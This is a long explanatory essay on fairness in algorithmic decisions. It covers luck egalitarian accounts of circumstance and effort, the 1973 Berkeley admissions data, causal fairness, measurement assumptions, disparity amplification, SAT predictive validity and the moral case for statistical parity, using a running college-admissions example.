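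An 18-year-old usually lives where her parents live, so under Cohen's rule her postcode is a circumstance. Adults have more choice, but only among places they can afford. Dworkin would hold a man responsible for turning down a better job to stay near his football club, but not for the rents that keep him out of other districts.

A one-year career gap looks the same in the data whether the applicant was ill, sailing or nursing her dying father. Illness is a circumstance under both rules, and sailing counts as effort in the wide sense. The applicant who nursed her father could have refused, and she would make the same choice again, so both rules seem to hold her accountable for the gap. Anderson objected to this kind of result. A society following Roemer could avoid it by counting caregiving as a circumstance, if its data include the reason for the gap.

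A missed payment in a credit history may follow a redundancy or a spending spree. If the borrower is a gambler who hates his craving, Dworkin's rule counts the craving as a circumstance, while Cohen's depends on whether he could have resisted it or sought treatment. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without training in AI to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. One participant wanted to check how often the model gave a good rating to foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were good risks. On this criterion, a late payment should not rule out a good rating for someone who has since become reliable.

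Choice of school subject is perhaps the hardest feature to classify. A pupil can't choose advanced mathematics if her school doesn't teach it, and even if it does, her choice still depends on her earlier teachers, her parents and her friends' choices. Much of this is circumstance under Cohen's rule, but under Dworkin's the choice counts as effort if she is happy with it. A society might use age to decide, holding people accountable for subjects they chose at 18 but not for those they chose at 14.

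### Features that mix the two

All four features can reflect both circumstance and effort. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* gives the example of a talented child from a circus family who practises hard to become an acrobat. Her family is a matter of luck, but it also leads her to practise more, so nobody can divide her skill into a part that came from luck and a part that came from effort.

The paper argues that society clearly needs to separate circumstance from effort only when a circumstance affects access to a broad range of desirable positions. Growing up in a circus helps with very few jobs, whereas a person's race can make it harder to compete for nearly all of them. On this view, the college should find out whether the schools that lowered group B's marks also keep its members out of other courses and careers. If they do, the college still has to separate influences that the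 paper considers inseparable.

The usual statistical shortcut is to choose one feature that justifies unequal results and compare only people who share it. Conditional statistical parity holds if, for every value e of the justifying feature E,

P(D = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(D = 1 | E = e, G = B)

The college's original rule satisfies this formula, as it does the economists' formula, if E is the test band. This formula also treats all of E as effort, including any effect of bad schools on the marks, so its result is reliable only if E is chosen well.

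### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

The best-known example of this problem comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied 12,763 applications for the autumn of 1973 in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in.

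Individual departments made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men, a total shortfall of 64 men.

The textbook chapter *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments that show how this can happen.

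| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at only a slightly lower rate in the other two. Their overall admission rate was much lower because more than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while more than nine in ten women applied to the other four. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

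To hold department fixed across the whole university, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women. The university admitted 1,493, or 60 more. In the four previous years, the number of women admitted had ranged from 4 fewer to 25 more than expected, and these differences were all small enough to be due to chance.

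If choice of department counts as effort, Berkeley treated women fairly or even slightly favoured them, but if it counts as circumstance, the gap between 44% and 35% still needs to be addressed. Bickel and colleagues largely cleared the admissions committees but thought that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and less well funded fields. Many of the departments that were easier to enter required mathematics, which girls had been less likely to study.

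Cohen's rule counts much of this as circumstance, because a graduate cannot quickly make up for years of missing mathematics. Dworkin's rule would hold a woman responsible for applying to English if she loves English and would not swap it for engineering, but not if she wanted to be an engineer and lacked the preparation. The admissions data do not distinguish between these two women.

Calling the choice of department a circumstance shifts attention to those who could change the situation, such as schools that could teach more girls mathematics or a university that could fund more places in crowded departments. It does not imply that the English department did anything wrong. A university that deliberately underfunded the departments women preferred would still pass the department-by-department check.

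Equal admission rates within a department don't prove fairness either. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified. If the few women who applied to department B were much better prepared than the men, admitting 68% of them and 63% of the men could still be discrimination against women.

### Causal diagrams and acceptable paths

A causal diagram makes these assumptions explicit, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a simple diagram for Berkeley, an arrow from sex to the admission decision represents committees treating men and women differently. A second path runs from sex to choice of department, and from there to the decision. Someone who uses path-specific fairness marks each path as acceptable or unacceptable, then tries to remove only the unacceptable influences.

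The table is enough for a rough calculation. If women had applied to the same departments as they did, but each department had admitted them at its rate for men, about 30% would have got in. That matches the actual figure, so on this calculation the whole gap comes from choice of department. If women had instead applied in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its actual rate for women, about 51% would have got in, compared with 45% of men. The direct influence of sex is therefore either nothing, using women's choices of department, or about seven points in women's favour, using men's. The second figure depends heavily on department A, which might not have admitted 82% of women if far more had applied.

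Both calculations assume that no other factor influences both which department people apply to and whether they are admitted. The statistician William Kruskal suggested that state of residence might. For example, a department could discriminate by admitting all men from California, all women from elsewhere, and no one else. If half of its applicants of each sex were Californian, it would admit 50% of men and 50% of women, and the totals would not show the discrimination.

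In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have had the same chance of a favourable decision if she had belonged to the other group. For an applicant from B with features x, it can be written

P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

where D_A and D_B are the decisions she would get as a member of each group. Checking this takes three steps. We use her record to estimate things we can't observe, such as her diligence. We then change her group, along with everything that group membership affects, such as her schooling and marks. Finally, we run the decision again.

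Counterfactual fairness in this form treats every path from group to decision as unacceptable, including paths through free choices that differ between groups. Path-specific versions let the analyst exempt some paths. Suppose 200 members of B would have reached the high band if they had attended A's schools, and the remaining difference from A's 250 comes from how many people chose to revise. A college that accepts only the effect of revision could share its places in the ratio 250 to 200, which gives A about 194 and B about 156. The selection rates would be 39% and 31%, so the college would accept 8 points of the original 30-point gap and remove the rest.

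The figure of 200 is a guess, because nobody has observed B's members attending A's schools. Two causal models can fit the same data equally well but imply different outcomes for a particular person had their circumstances been different. When marking the path, the analyst also decides whether revising less is effort, which is a moral question that no diagram can settle.

### How people treat effort that circumstances have shaped

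If Roemer is right that society should draw the line between circumstance and effort, it is useful to know where people draw it. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework...*, asked 90 online workers which facts about a defendant should be allowed to affect a court's decision. Most accepted previous convictions and the seriousness of the charge, and most rejected race. They were more divided on sex and age, but on average they rejected sex and accepted age.

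The same people then compared pairs of defendants and chose who deserved more leniency. On average they favoured women and non-white defendants, although they had just said that sex and race should not matter. They may have been inconsistent or allowing for disadvantages they associated with race.

Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether people allow for the effect of circumstance on effort. He hired online workers to find email addresses and used a lottery to set their pay at 50 or 10 cents per task. Workers who knew they would earn 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they would earn 10 cents. He then asked 653 American adults to decide how a well-paid and a badly paid worker should share their joint earnings, given how many tasks each had done.

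Half of these judges learned that the workers had known their rates before they started. The other half learned that the workers had found out only after they finished, so the rates could not have affected how hard they worked. The judges gave the badly paid worker 43.6% of the money in the first case and 44.1% in the second. If they had allowed for low pay discouraging effort, they would have given him more in the first case. The results rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence.

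The judges compensated the lower-paid worker for the low rate itself, since he would have received only 31.9% if they had not intervened. They also knew that pay affects effort. On average, they guessed that workers did 3.5 times as many tasks at the higher rate, and the true figure was 3.3. Reminding another group of judges of this effect just before they decided made no difference.

A further experiment with 945 people suggests one reason. Some judges learned how many tasks the badly paid worker had committed to do at the higher rate. They gave him 9.7 points more if he would have matched the other worker than if he would have done no extra work. Judges without this information treated him much like someone who would have done no extra work, apparently because they would not give him credit for effort they could not verify. An analyst who uses a causal model to estimate how a particular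 person would have behaved has the same problem of verification.

Many people ignored the information even when they had it. Andre estimated from the pattern of decisions that 40% of Americans reward the work people actually do, while 28% reward the work people would have done in equal circumstances. Another 16% leave earnings as they are, and 15% always divide them equally.

There are reasons to agree with the 40%. The badly paid worker had the free time that the other worker gave up, and paying people for work they would have done but didn't weakens their reason to work. But it seems inconsistent to say that circumstances should not affect rewards and then let them affect rewards by discouraging people. Andre also described an employee who doesn't try for a promotion because his boss never promotes Black people. 81% of respondents considered the circumstances unfair, yet 96% considered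 the unequal result fair.

*Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) similarly reports that people redistributed less in response to luck when it gave workers unequal opportunities than when it decided the outcome directly. One explanation is that hard work can sometimes overcome a poor opportunity but can't change the result of a coin flip.

The college can learn from surveys like these which rules applicants are likely to accept and where opinion is divided, but they are a poor substitute for the political decision Roemer had in mind. The workers whom Yaghini and colleagues questioned were 65% liberal and only 4% Hispanic, and they could not debate the issue with the people affected. Yaghini and colleagues do not recommend settling moral dilemmas by averaging ordinary people's opinions. Andre's judges changed their decisions when they learned more, so some of their original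 answers reflected missing information as well as moral views. Even a settled majority view would not by itself resolve the complaint of the employee who had no chance of promotion.

### Measuring effort by a person's trajectory

*Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the effort a person has already made. Its measure tracks how a feature such as income or arrests has changed over time, and gives more credit for improvement to people who faced greater disadvantage. Earlier technical work often defined effort as how much a person would have to change to get a better decision from a model. That amount changes whenever the model changes, even though the person's history stays the same.

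They tested the first part of this idea on 149 American graduates. Each saw either defendants' yearly arrests or households' yearly incomes over four years, and rated how similar pairs were in trend, in total and overall. Overall similarity correlated more strongly with similarity in trend (0.71 for arrests and 0.79 for income) than with similarity in total (0.50 and 0.65). Participants also gave each person a "fair" risk score. Differences in these scores also correlated more strongly with differences in trend (0.42 for arrests and 0.50 for income) than with differences in total (0.21 and 0.25).

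This shows that people pay attention to trends, but not that they were rewarding effort. The participants were estimating risk, and someone whose arrests are rising may simply seem more likely to offend again. A trend is also a mixed feature, since a household's income can rise because of hard work or because a new factory opened nearby.

For income, Nguyen and colleagues calculate effort as

effort = m × 1/(1 + e^(−a))

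where a is the average yearly change in income, in units of $10,000, and m measures disadvantage. They had no records of individuals' childhoods, so they used race as what they call an imperfect proxy for childhood poverty. In 2012 the child poverty rate was 39% for Black Americans and 13% for white Americans. Dividing by the highest rate gives m = 1 for every Black household and one third for every white household, whatever its own history.

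The experiment did not test this multiplier, which has strange effects. No white household can score above one third, however fast its income rises, while a Black household whose income falls by $5,000 a year scores 0.38. A white household whose income rises by about $22,000 a year and a Black household whose income falls by about $8,500 a year both score 0.3. Under Nguyen and colleagues' group measure of fairness, a model must then give Black and white households with the same score the same average prediction.

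## Stating what the data are assumed to show about group differences

Once a college has decided which facts about applicants should count, it still has to measure them. It wants to know how able and diligent applicants are and to admit those who will learn the subject, but it has only their marks and a record of which students finish. A gap between groups in these records may be a real difference, a fault in the measurement or both, and the records alone don't show which.

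### Construct, observed and decision spaces

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish what decision-makers want to know from what they have measured. They describe three "spaces", each a collection of people or decisions with a distance between any two of them. The construct space contains people's true qualities, such as grit, and two people are close together if they really are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. The observed space contains measurements, such as scores on a questionnaire about grit. The decision space contains the possible results, such as admission or rejection.

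The link between a construct and its measurement can be weak. For example, an employer uses years of experience to measure knowledge of a job, and a tool for parole decisions uses age to measure aversion to risk. The designer of an algorithm controls only the step from measurements to decisions, because examiners, schools and police officers have already produced the measurements.

The college also has to choose its construct. Bad schools may have made members of group B less ready for the course. If the college wants people who are ready now, a test that records this difference is accurate. If it wants people who would have done well with equal schooling, the same test understates what members of B can do. Two people who agree about all the facts can therefore disagree about whether the test is biased, because they have different constructs in mind.

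### Two assumptions that can both be true

Nobody can observe the construct, so the college has to assume something about it. Under the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", or WYSIWYG, measured distances between people nearly match the real ones. They contrast this with "structural bias", in which measurement distorts differences between groups more than differences within them. Random errors that affect everyone alike are not structural bias, and ordinary statistical methods can deal with them.

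The other assumption, "we're all equal" (WAE), is that the construct has nearly the same distribution in every group, though individuals can still differ greatly. WAE can also be read as a moral claim that the college should treat the groups as if they did not differ, even though they do, because the cause was outside people's control. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but evidence about the test can count against only the factual reading.

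WYSIWYG is about the measurement and WAE is about the groups, so they can both be true or both be false.

| | Measurement accurate | Measurement distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Groups equal | The data show no gap | Any gap in the data comes from the measurement |
| Groups differ | The gap in the data is real | The gap in the data may be too large or too small |

In *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) blur this distinction by describing WAE as the assumption that biased observation causes any difference between groups. That follows only if the groups are equal and the data show a gap. They report that in 2015 the average mathematics score on the SAT entrance test was 428 for Black test-takers and 534 for white test-takers. Someone who assumes that both groups are equally well prepared must conclude that the test is badly biased. But a critic of American schools can say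 that the test is accurate, that many Black students really are less prepared, and that this is a serious injustice.

Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, correctly note that the two assumptions contradict each other when the data show a gap between groups. They discuss software that predicts which students will struggle, so that a university can help them. They accept that grading can be biased but still favour WYSIWYG, because a student's final average follows from her earlier grades, whether or not those grades were fair.

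This works if the construct is the average the university will record. But Dunkelau and Duong also say the construct space contains the grade a student should have received without discrimination, and biased grading makes WYSIWYG false for that construct. Their argument is good enough to justify offering help, because a student who is about to fail needs it even if her grades are unfair. It would be a poor argument for using the same predictions to decide whom to admit.

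### What each assumption guarantees

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space. The college doesn't know who is close, but under WYSIWYG it can rely on marks instead. Suppose the test changes the distance between any two applicants by at most 1 point, and the college's scoring rule changes it by at most 2 more. Two applicants whose real abilities are 3 points apart will then get scores at most 6 points apart. Under WYSIWYG, a rule that treats people with similar marks similarly also does so for people with similar abilities. This isn't guaranteed without WYSIWYG, because two equally able applicants may have very different marks.

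Friedler and colleagues then proved that a yes-or-no decision breaks this kind of fairness even if the measurement is accurate. Imagine the applicants standing in order of their exact marks. The college rejects the people at one end and admits the people at the other, so somewhere along the line a rejected applicant stands next to an admitted one, and the two may be almost identical. (The proof assumes that ability varies continuously. A small college might be lucky and find a wide gap at its cut-off.)

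Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, whose earlier definition of fairness inspired this one, compared people's chances instead of their results. A college could apply their approach by holding a lottery in which each extra mark slightly raises an applicant's chance of a place. Two applicants with nearly the same marks would then have nearly the same chance, but one might get in while the other did not, and some places would go to weaker applicants.

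Friedler and colleagues use a different standard for groups, which they call non-discrimination. The whole process, from people's true qualities to the final decisions, must not shift the groups relative to each other by much more than it rearranges people within them. Under WAE the groups start in the same position, so a rule that gives both groups the same distribution of decisions meets the standard. Statistical parity does this for yes-or-no decisions. The theorem requires no assumptions about the test, so it holds however biased the test is. But meeting the standard does little for individuals, since the college could still fill B's places by lottery.

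Each approach goes wrong when its assumption is false. Suppose members of A are really 5 marks ahead on average, but a biased test puts them 15 marks ahead. A college that trusts the marks gives A an unfair 10-mark advantage. A college that gives both groups the same results ignores the real 5-mark difference, which Friedler and colleagues count as discrimination against A. They do not say which assumption is right, but they want designers to state which one their system uses.

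Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, later distinguished the features used in a decision from the outcome it aims at, and allowed a separate assumption about each. For example, a college can trust its entrance test but distrust its completion records, or the other way round.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply the two assumptions to the outcome. Let C = 1 mean that a person would truly succeed, and Y = 1 that the college would record a success. Under WYSIWYG, C and Y are the same for everyone. Under WAE, true success is equally common in both groups. A rule amplifies disparity if the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in true success:

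|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| > |P(C = 1 | G = A) − P(C = 1 | G = B)|

Under the college's original rule, the selection rates are 30 points apart, while the base rates (62% and 44%) are 18 points apart. Even if the completion records are accurate, the rule amplifies the disparity because it selects only the high band, where A most outnumbers B.

The college can reply that it cannot tell which middle scorers will finish. Yeom and Tschantz would accept this as an explanation, but they treat amplification as a reason to investigate further, and the college might find that it needs better information about its applicants. They do not offer an algorithm that removes the amplification, because they think that would leave its cause in place and might introduce another kind of discrimination.

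They use the idea mainly to explain why people favour different statistical measures. In their view, an assumption supports a measure if it implies that every rule satisfying the measure avoids amplification, and that a perfect rule, which selects exactly the people who would succeed, satisfies the measure.

Statistical parity always meets the first condition, because a gap of zero can't exceed anything, but it meets the second only under WAE. If true success is more common in A, a perfect rule selects more people from A and so violates parity.

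Equalised odds meets both conditions under WYSIWYG. Suppose a rule admits a share t of would-be finishers and a share f of would-be dropouts, the same in each group. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of tb + f(1 − b), so the gap between the groups is

(t − f) × (b_A − b_B)

Since t and f both lie between 0 and 1, this gap can't be larger than the gap in base rates. A perfect rule also satisfies equalised odds, because it admits all the finishers and none of the dropouts in both groups. If the records are biased, equalised odds no longer keeps the gap within the real difference between the groups. Suppose both groups actually finish at the same rate, but the records show 62% and 44%. A rule that matches the records exactly satisfies equalised odds and produces an 18-point gap that reflects no real difference in finishing rates.

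Yeom and Tschantz also proved that predictive parity puts no useful limit on the gap under either assumption.

A rule that avoids amplification can still be very unfair. In one of their examples, half of each group would truly succeed. The rule gives every member of one group the correct decision and every member of the other group the wrong one. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so there is no amplification. The definition also ignores direction, so if the college reversed the 18-point gap to favour B, that would not count as amplification either.

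Another weakness is that the definition compares only the sizes of the two gaps. A college could set quotas 18 points apart and fill them by lottery, and it would pass under WYSIWYG without looking at anyone's prospects. Yeom and Tschantz therefore give a stricter version, which also takes account of how strongly the decision depends on true success. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap in selection rates must not exceed

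[P(D = 1 | C = 1) − P(D = 1 | C = 0)] × the gap in true success

The original rule admits 53% of all would-be finishers and 15% of all would-be dropouts. Under WYSIWYG, the stricter version therefore allows a gap of only about 7 points, less than a quarter of the gap the original rule produces.

### When only part of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither WAE nor WYSIWYG is likely to be exactly true. Their hybrid view supposes that a share α of the recorded gap is real, where α lies between 0 and 1:

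gap in true success = α × gap in recorded success

The matching test requires the gap in selection rates to be no larger than α times the recorded gap. This is statistical parity when α = 0. With α = 1, it is looser than equalised odds because it limits only the gap, not the error rates.

Suppose the college records a student as a finisher only if she completes the course within three years. Some members of B have to work to pay the fees, and 45 whom the college would record as dropouts would finish in a fourth year. If the college counts finishing in four years as success, B's true rate is 53%, not 44%. The real gap is then 9 points, so α is 0.5. If there were 90 such students, the groups would have equal success rates and α would be 0.

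For each value, the table shows the most unequal allowed division of the 350 places when the college chooses the highest scorers in each group.

| Rule | Gap in selection rates | Places, A | Places, B | Expected recorded finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 30 points | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| α = 1 | 18 points | 220 | 130 | 274 |
| α = 0.5 | 9 points | about 197 | about 153 | about 269 |
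| α = 0 | 0 points | 175 | 175 | 265 |

If α is below 1, the last column shows too few successes, because some people the college records as dropouts do succeed.

Choosing the wrong α has different costs in each direction. If the college sets it too high, the rule may amplify disparity. If it sets α too low, accuracy suffers. Suppose the whole 18-point gap is real and the college insists on statistical parity. If it admits the same share s of each group, it must make the wrong decision about at least |62% − s| of A and |44% − s| of B. These two error rates add up to at least 18 points, so their average is at least 9 points, and the average accuracy for the two groups can't exceed 91%. Yeom and Tschantz proved the general version of this bound:

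accuracy ≤ 1 − ½ × the gap in true success

The bound applies to a college that can admit as many people as it likes, so it is of little use for one with 350 places. If that college could predict perfectly who would finish, it could give 175 places to future finishers from A and 175 to future finishers from B, since B has 220 of them. Everyone it admitted would finish, so parity would not reduce the number of finishers. In the table, parity leads to 15 fewer finishers because the test can't identify the future finishers in B's middle band. The college could therefore reduce this loss by improving its test, even if the real gap between the groups stayed the same.

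Yeom and Tschantz suggest setting α through social research and public debate. Researchers can help by comparing the records with another measure of the same construct.

### Health costs and arrests

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example of such a comparison. It examines commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used this as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were similarly accurate for Black and white patients, so a check against the recorded label, cost, would have found little wrong.

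The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so low costs did not mean good health. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

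This test was possible because the hospital also had a count of patients' illnesses, which is much closer to the construct than cost is. But the count depends on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. If Black patients have less access to doctors, the count understates their illness too, and the real bias was larger than the measured bias.

Crime data are harder to check because researchers seldom have a second record of the same people's behaviour. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data show only whether the authorities caught him. Yeom and Tschantz cite a newspaper investigation of marijuana arrests in New York City as evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime. This is a good reason to doubt records of minor drug offences, but a weaker reason to doubt records of murder or armed robbery,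 which officers have less freedom to ignore.

Measurement error could account for the whole gap in recorded reoffending rates in the COMPAS data from Broward County. The recorded rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The same rates would result if 60% of each group had reoffended and the records had captured 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. In that case, α would be 0.

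Incomplete records can also make a real gap look smaller than it is. If they captured 80% of reoffenders in both groups, the true rates would be about 64% and 49%, and the real gap would be 15 points instead of 12. The hybrid view excludes this case because it limits α to at most 1. Knowing only that a record is incomplete doesn't show whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the recorded one, so someone who suspects that the record is biased needs evidence of how much it misses in each group.

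### Do admission tests underestimate disadvantaged students?

Universities have much better data than courts because they can compare students' test scores with their later grades. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, an earlier paper by Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, states that the SAT systematically overestimates the college potential of privileged students and underestimates that of less privileged ones. It follows Fishkin in attributing this to expensive test preparation, and counts it as a violation of formal equality of opportunity because the test's accuracy depends on something irrelevant to college.

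To test such a claim, researchers use one formula to predict every student's grades from her SAT score and then check whether each group does better or worse than predicted. If the SAT underestimated less privileged students, they would get better grades than the formula predicts.

Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, did this for 223,858 students at 171 American universities. The table gives the average difference between actual and predicted first-year grades, on a scale where the top grade is usually 4. A minus sign means the group did worse than predicted.

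| Students | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from school grades | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Parents with a high school diploma only | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Parent with a graduate degree | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
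| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

For race and parents' education, the results are the opposite of what Arif Khan and colleagues state. The SAT slightly overestimated the grades of Black students and of students with less educated parents, and slightly underestimated those of white students and of students whose parents had graduate degrees. School grades alone overestimated the less privileged groups by more than the SAT did. Women are the only disadvantaged group in the table that the SAT underestimated, and expensive preparation is unlikely to explain that.

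The College Board, which published the study, owns the SAT and so has an interest in favorable results. But Marini and colleagues' results agree with the decades of earlier research they review. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) also found no sign that test scores underpredict the college performance of students from less advantaged backgrounds. It used admissions and transcript records from several of the most selective American universities, so its result may not hold elsewhere.

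*The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Freshman Grade Relationships* (2016) found that the link between test scores and grades became only slightly weaker after controlling for parents' income and education. This held in separate analyses of men, women and several racial groups. The finding is evidence against a related suspicion, that test scores predict grades only because both reflect family background.

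These findings are consistent with preparation inflating the scores of some privileged students while other influences push the group averages the other way. Marini and colleagues list possible influences, including the quality of early schooling, difficulties in adjusting to university and differences in how strictly courses are graded. If students of every race from weak schools do worse at university than their scores predict, a group that mostly attends weak schools will also do worse than predicted, even if the test works equally well for everyone within each school.

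The studies can't rule out bias in individual questions either. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some SAT verbal questions work differently for African American test-takers. A test can contain such questions and still overestimate the group's grades overall.

If a university wants to correct the SAT in the way Fishkin proposed, and its aim is to predict first-year grades, then on this evidence it should give bonus points to women but not to Black students. A strict policy of accuracy would even deduct points from Black students. The differences are small, however, and when the university uses both SAT scores and school grades, nearly all of them fall below the usual threshold for a "small" effect.

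Someone could defend the original claim by taking "college potential" to mean what students could achieve with better schools and fewer money worries. Bad schooling can lower both a student's test score and her university grades, so a study that uses grades to measure potential would not detect that the test underestimates hers. But this argument differs from the claim that preparation inflates rich students' scores, and it needs different evidence, such as how much students from weak schools improve when a university gives them extra teaching.

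## Judging group differences that are real

Suppose the college's records are accurate, and 62% of group A would finish the course but only 44% of group B would. Better measurement can't narrow this 18-point gap. But accurate records don't establish that the gap is fair, because they don't show how it arose.

### From potential to ability

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, added a stage to Friedler and colleagues' account of how people's qualities lead to measurements and then to decisions. In that account, the "construct space" contains the abilities people have now. Hertweck and colleagues placed a "potential space" before it, containing people's innate potential to develop those abilities. They took the idea from Rawls, who distinguished native endowments from trained abilities.

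Two groups with the same potential can end up with different abilities because their schools, family incomes and connections differ. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias". Measurement bias comes later, when a test or record doesn't accurately reflect people's abilities. In one of their examples, applicants for a sales job come from two groups, one of which had less money. More people in that group did odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, and the group is now less skilled at selling. An interviewer who judged everyone's skill perfectly would still find this gap.

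England's school exam grades in 2020 involved both kinds of bias. The exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict grades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that the algorithm relied on each school's past results, so an excellent pupil at a weak school could get a lower grade than she deserved. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. This dealt with the measurement bias but not with the years of unequal schooling that had left some pupils knowing less than others.

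The assumption that "we're all equal" can therefore mean that groups have equal potential or that they have equal abilities now. Someone can consistently accept either claim, both, or neither. If its records are accurate, the college has to give up the claim that the groups are now equally able to finish, but it can still believe that they had equal potential.

### When does a real difference call for parity?

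Hertweck and colleagues infer from Friedler and colleagues' work that statistical parity should be used if, and only if, the measurements are biased and the groups currently have equal abilities. Parity gives different decisions to people with similar abilities when the measurements are accurate, and it ignores a real difference when the groups' abilities differ. The college's records are accurate and the groups differ in ability, so the rule gives the college no reason to use parity.

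This reasoning is about distances between people. Hertweck and colleagues wanted a moral reason, and found one in a lending example from Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). A bank's records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. This may be because clerks gave men more leeway with deadlines, or because more women are single parents, whose children make their expenses unpredictable.

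Hertweck and colleagues class the clerks' leniency as measurement bias, because men and women who were equally good at repaying ended up with different records. They class single parenthood as life's bias, because the average woman really is less likely to repay. Binns had treated both as unjust social structures. He thought a bank that agreed could either use parity or adjust women's records before comparing individuals. Either way, a man might lose a loan to a woman with a worse record.

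A borrower can't control whether clerks treat men and women alike, or the social arrangements that make lone parents' finances precarious. If it is unfair for her to lose a loan because of the clerks, it seems equally unfair to lose it because of those arrangements. This suggests a broader rule that requires parity if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or life's bias.

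The analogy is imperfect because, as Hertweck and colleagues note, measurement bias is also open to an objection based on merit. A woman who repaid as reliably as a man has earned the same credit rating, but a woman who would have repaid as reliably in better circumstances has not earned it in the same way. Someone who thinks loans should depend on what people have done can therefore correct for the lenient clerks without correcting for single parenthood.

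The broader rule also covers too much, because some of life's bias may be fair. People are responsible for at least some of the choices that shape their abilities. It is harder to see how whole groups with equal potential could differ only through choice. If one group makes a certain choice much more often, something that no individual is responsible for has probably caused the difference. Hertweck and colleagues accept the force of this point, but they describe two other ways in which life's bias could be just:

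- Parents in one culture may read more bedtime stories to their children, which raises the children's IQ scores. Some philosophers think this is never unjust, although luck egalitarians disagree.
- A hereditary disease may be more common in one population, so a health service spends more on testing and treating its members. This is unequal treatment after birth, but it makes up for bad luck. (Here the groups do not have equal potential.)

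Hertweck and colleagues therefore narrowed the rule to require parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. For the course, the answer depends on where the 18 points come from.

| Source of the gap | Does the narrowed rule require parity? |
|---|---|
| Equal potential, but B had worse schools | Yes |
| Equal potential, but B's parents read fewer bedtime stories | Only if that inequality is unjust |
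| Equal potential, but B's members freely chose to study less | No |
| B has less native talent for the subject | No |

The last row fits Rawls's view better than luck egalitarianism. The rule is also all-or-nothing. If bad schools account for 12 of the 18 points and free choices for the other 6, the rule still requires full parity, which removes the fair part of the gap along with the unfair part. A college that wanted to correct only the unfair part could allow a 6-point gap in selection rates, with 190 places for A and 160 for B. It could expect 268 finishers, compared with 280 under its original rule and 265 under parity.

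### Injustice without a case for parity

Hertweck and colleagues then rejected even the narrowed rule with two counterexamples. The first is a severe congenital disorder that causes great pain and an early death. All children start with the same risk, but pollution during pregnancy increases it. Because of job discrimination, many mothers in the "green" group can only afford to live near chemical factories, so more green children than "orange" children develop the disorder. The groups had equal potential, and a clear injustice caused the difference between them.

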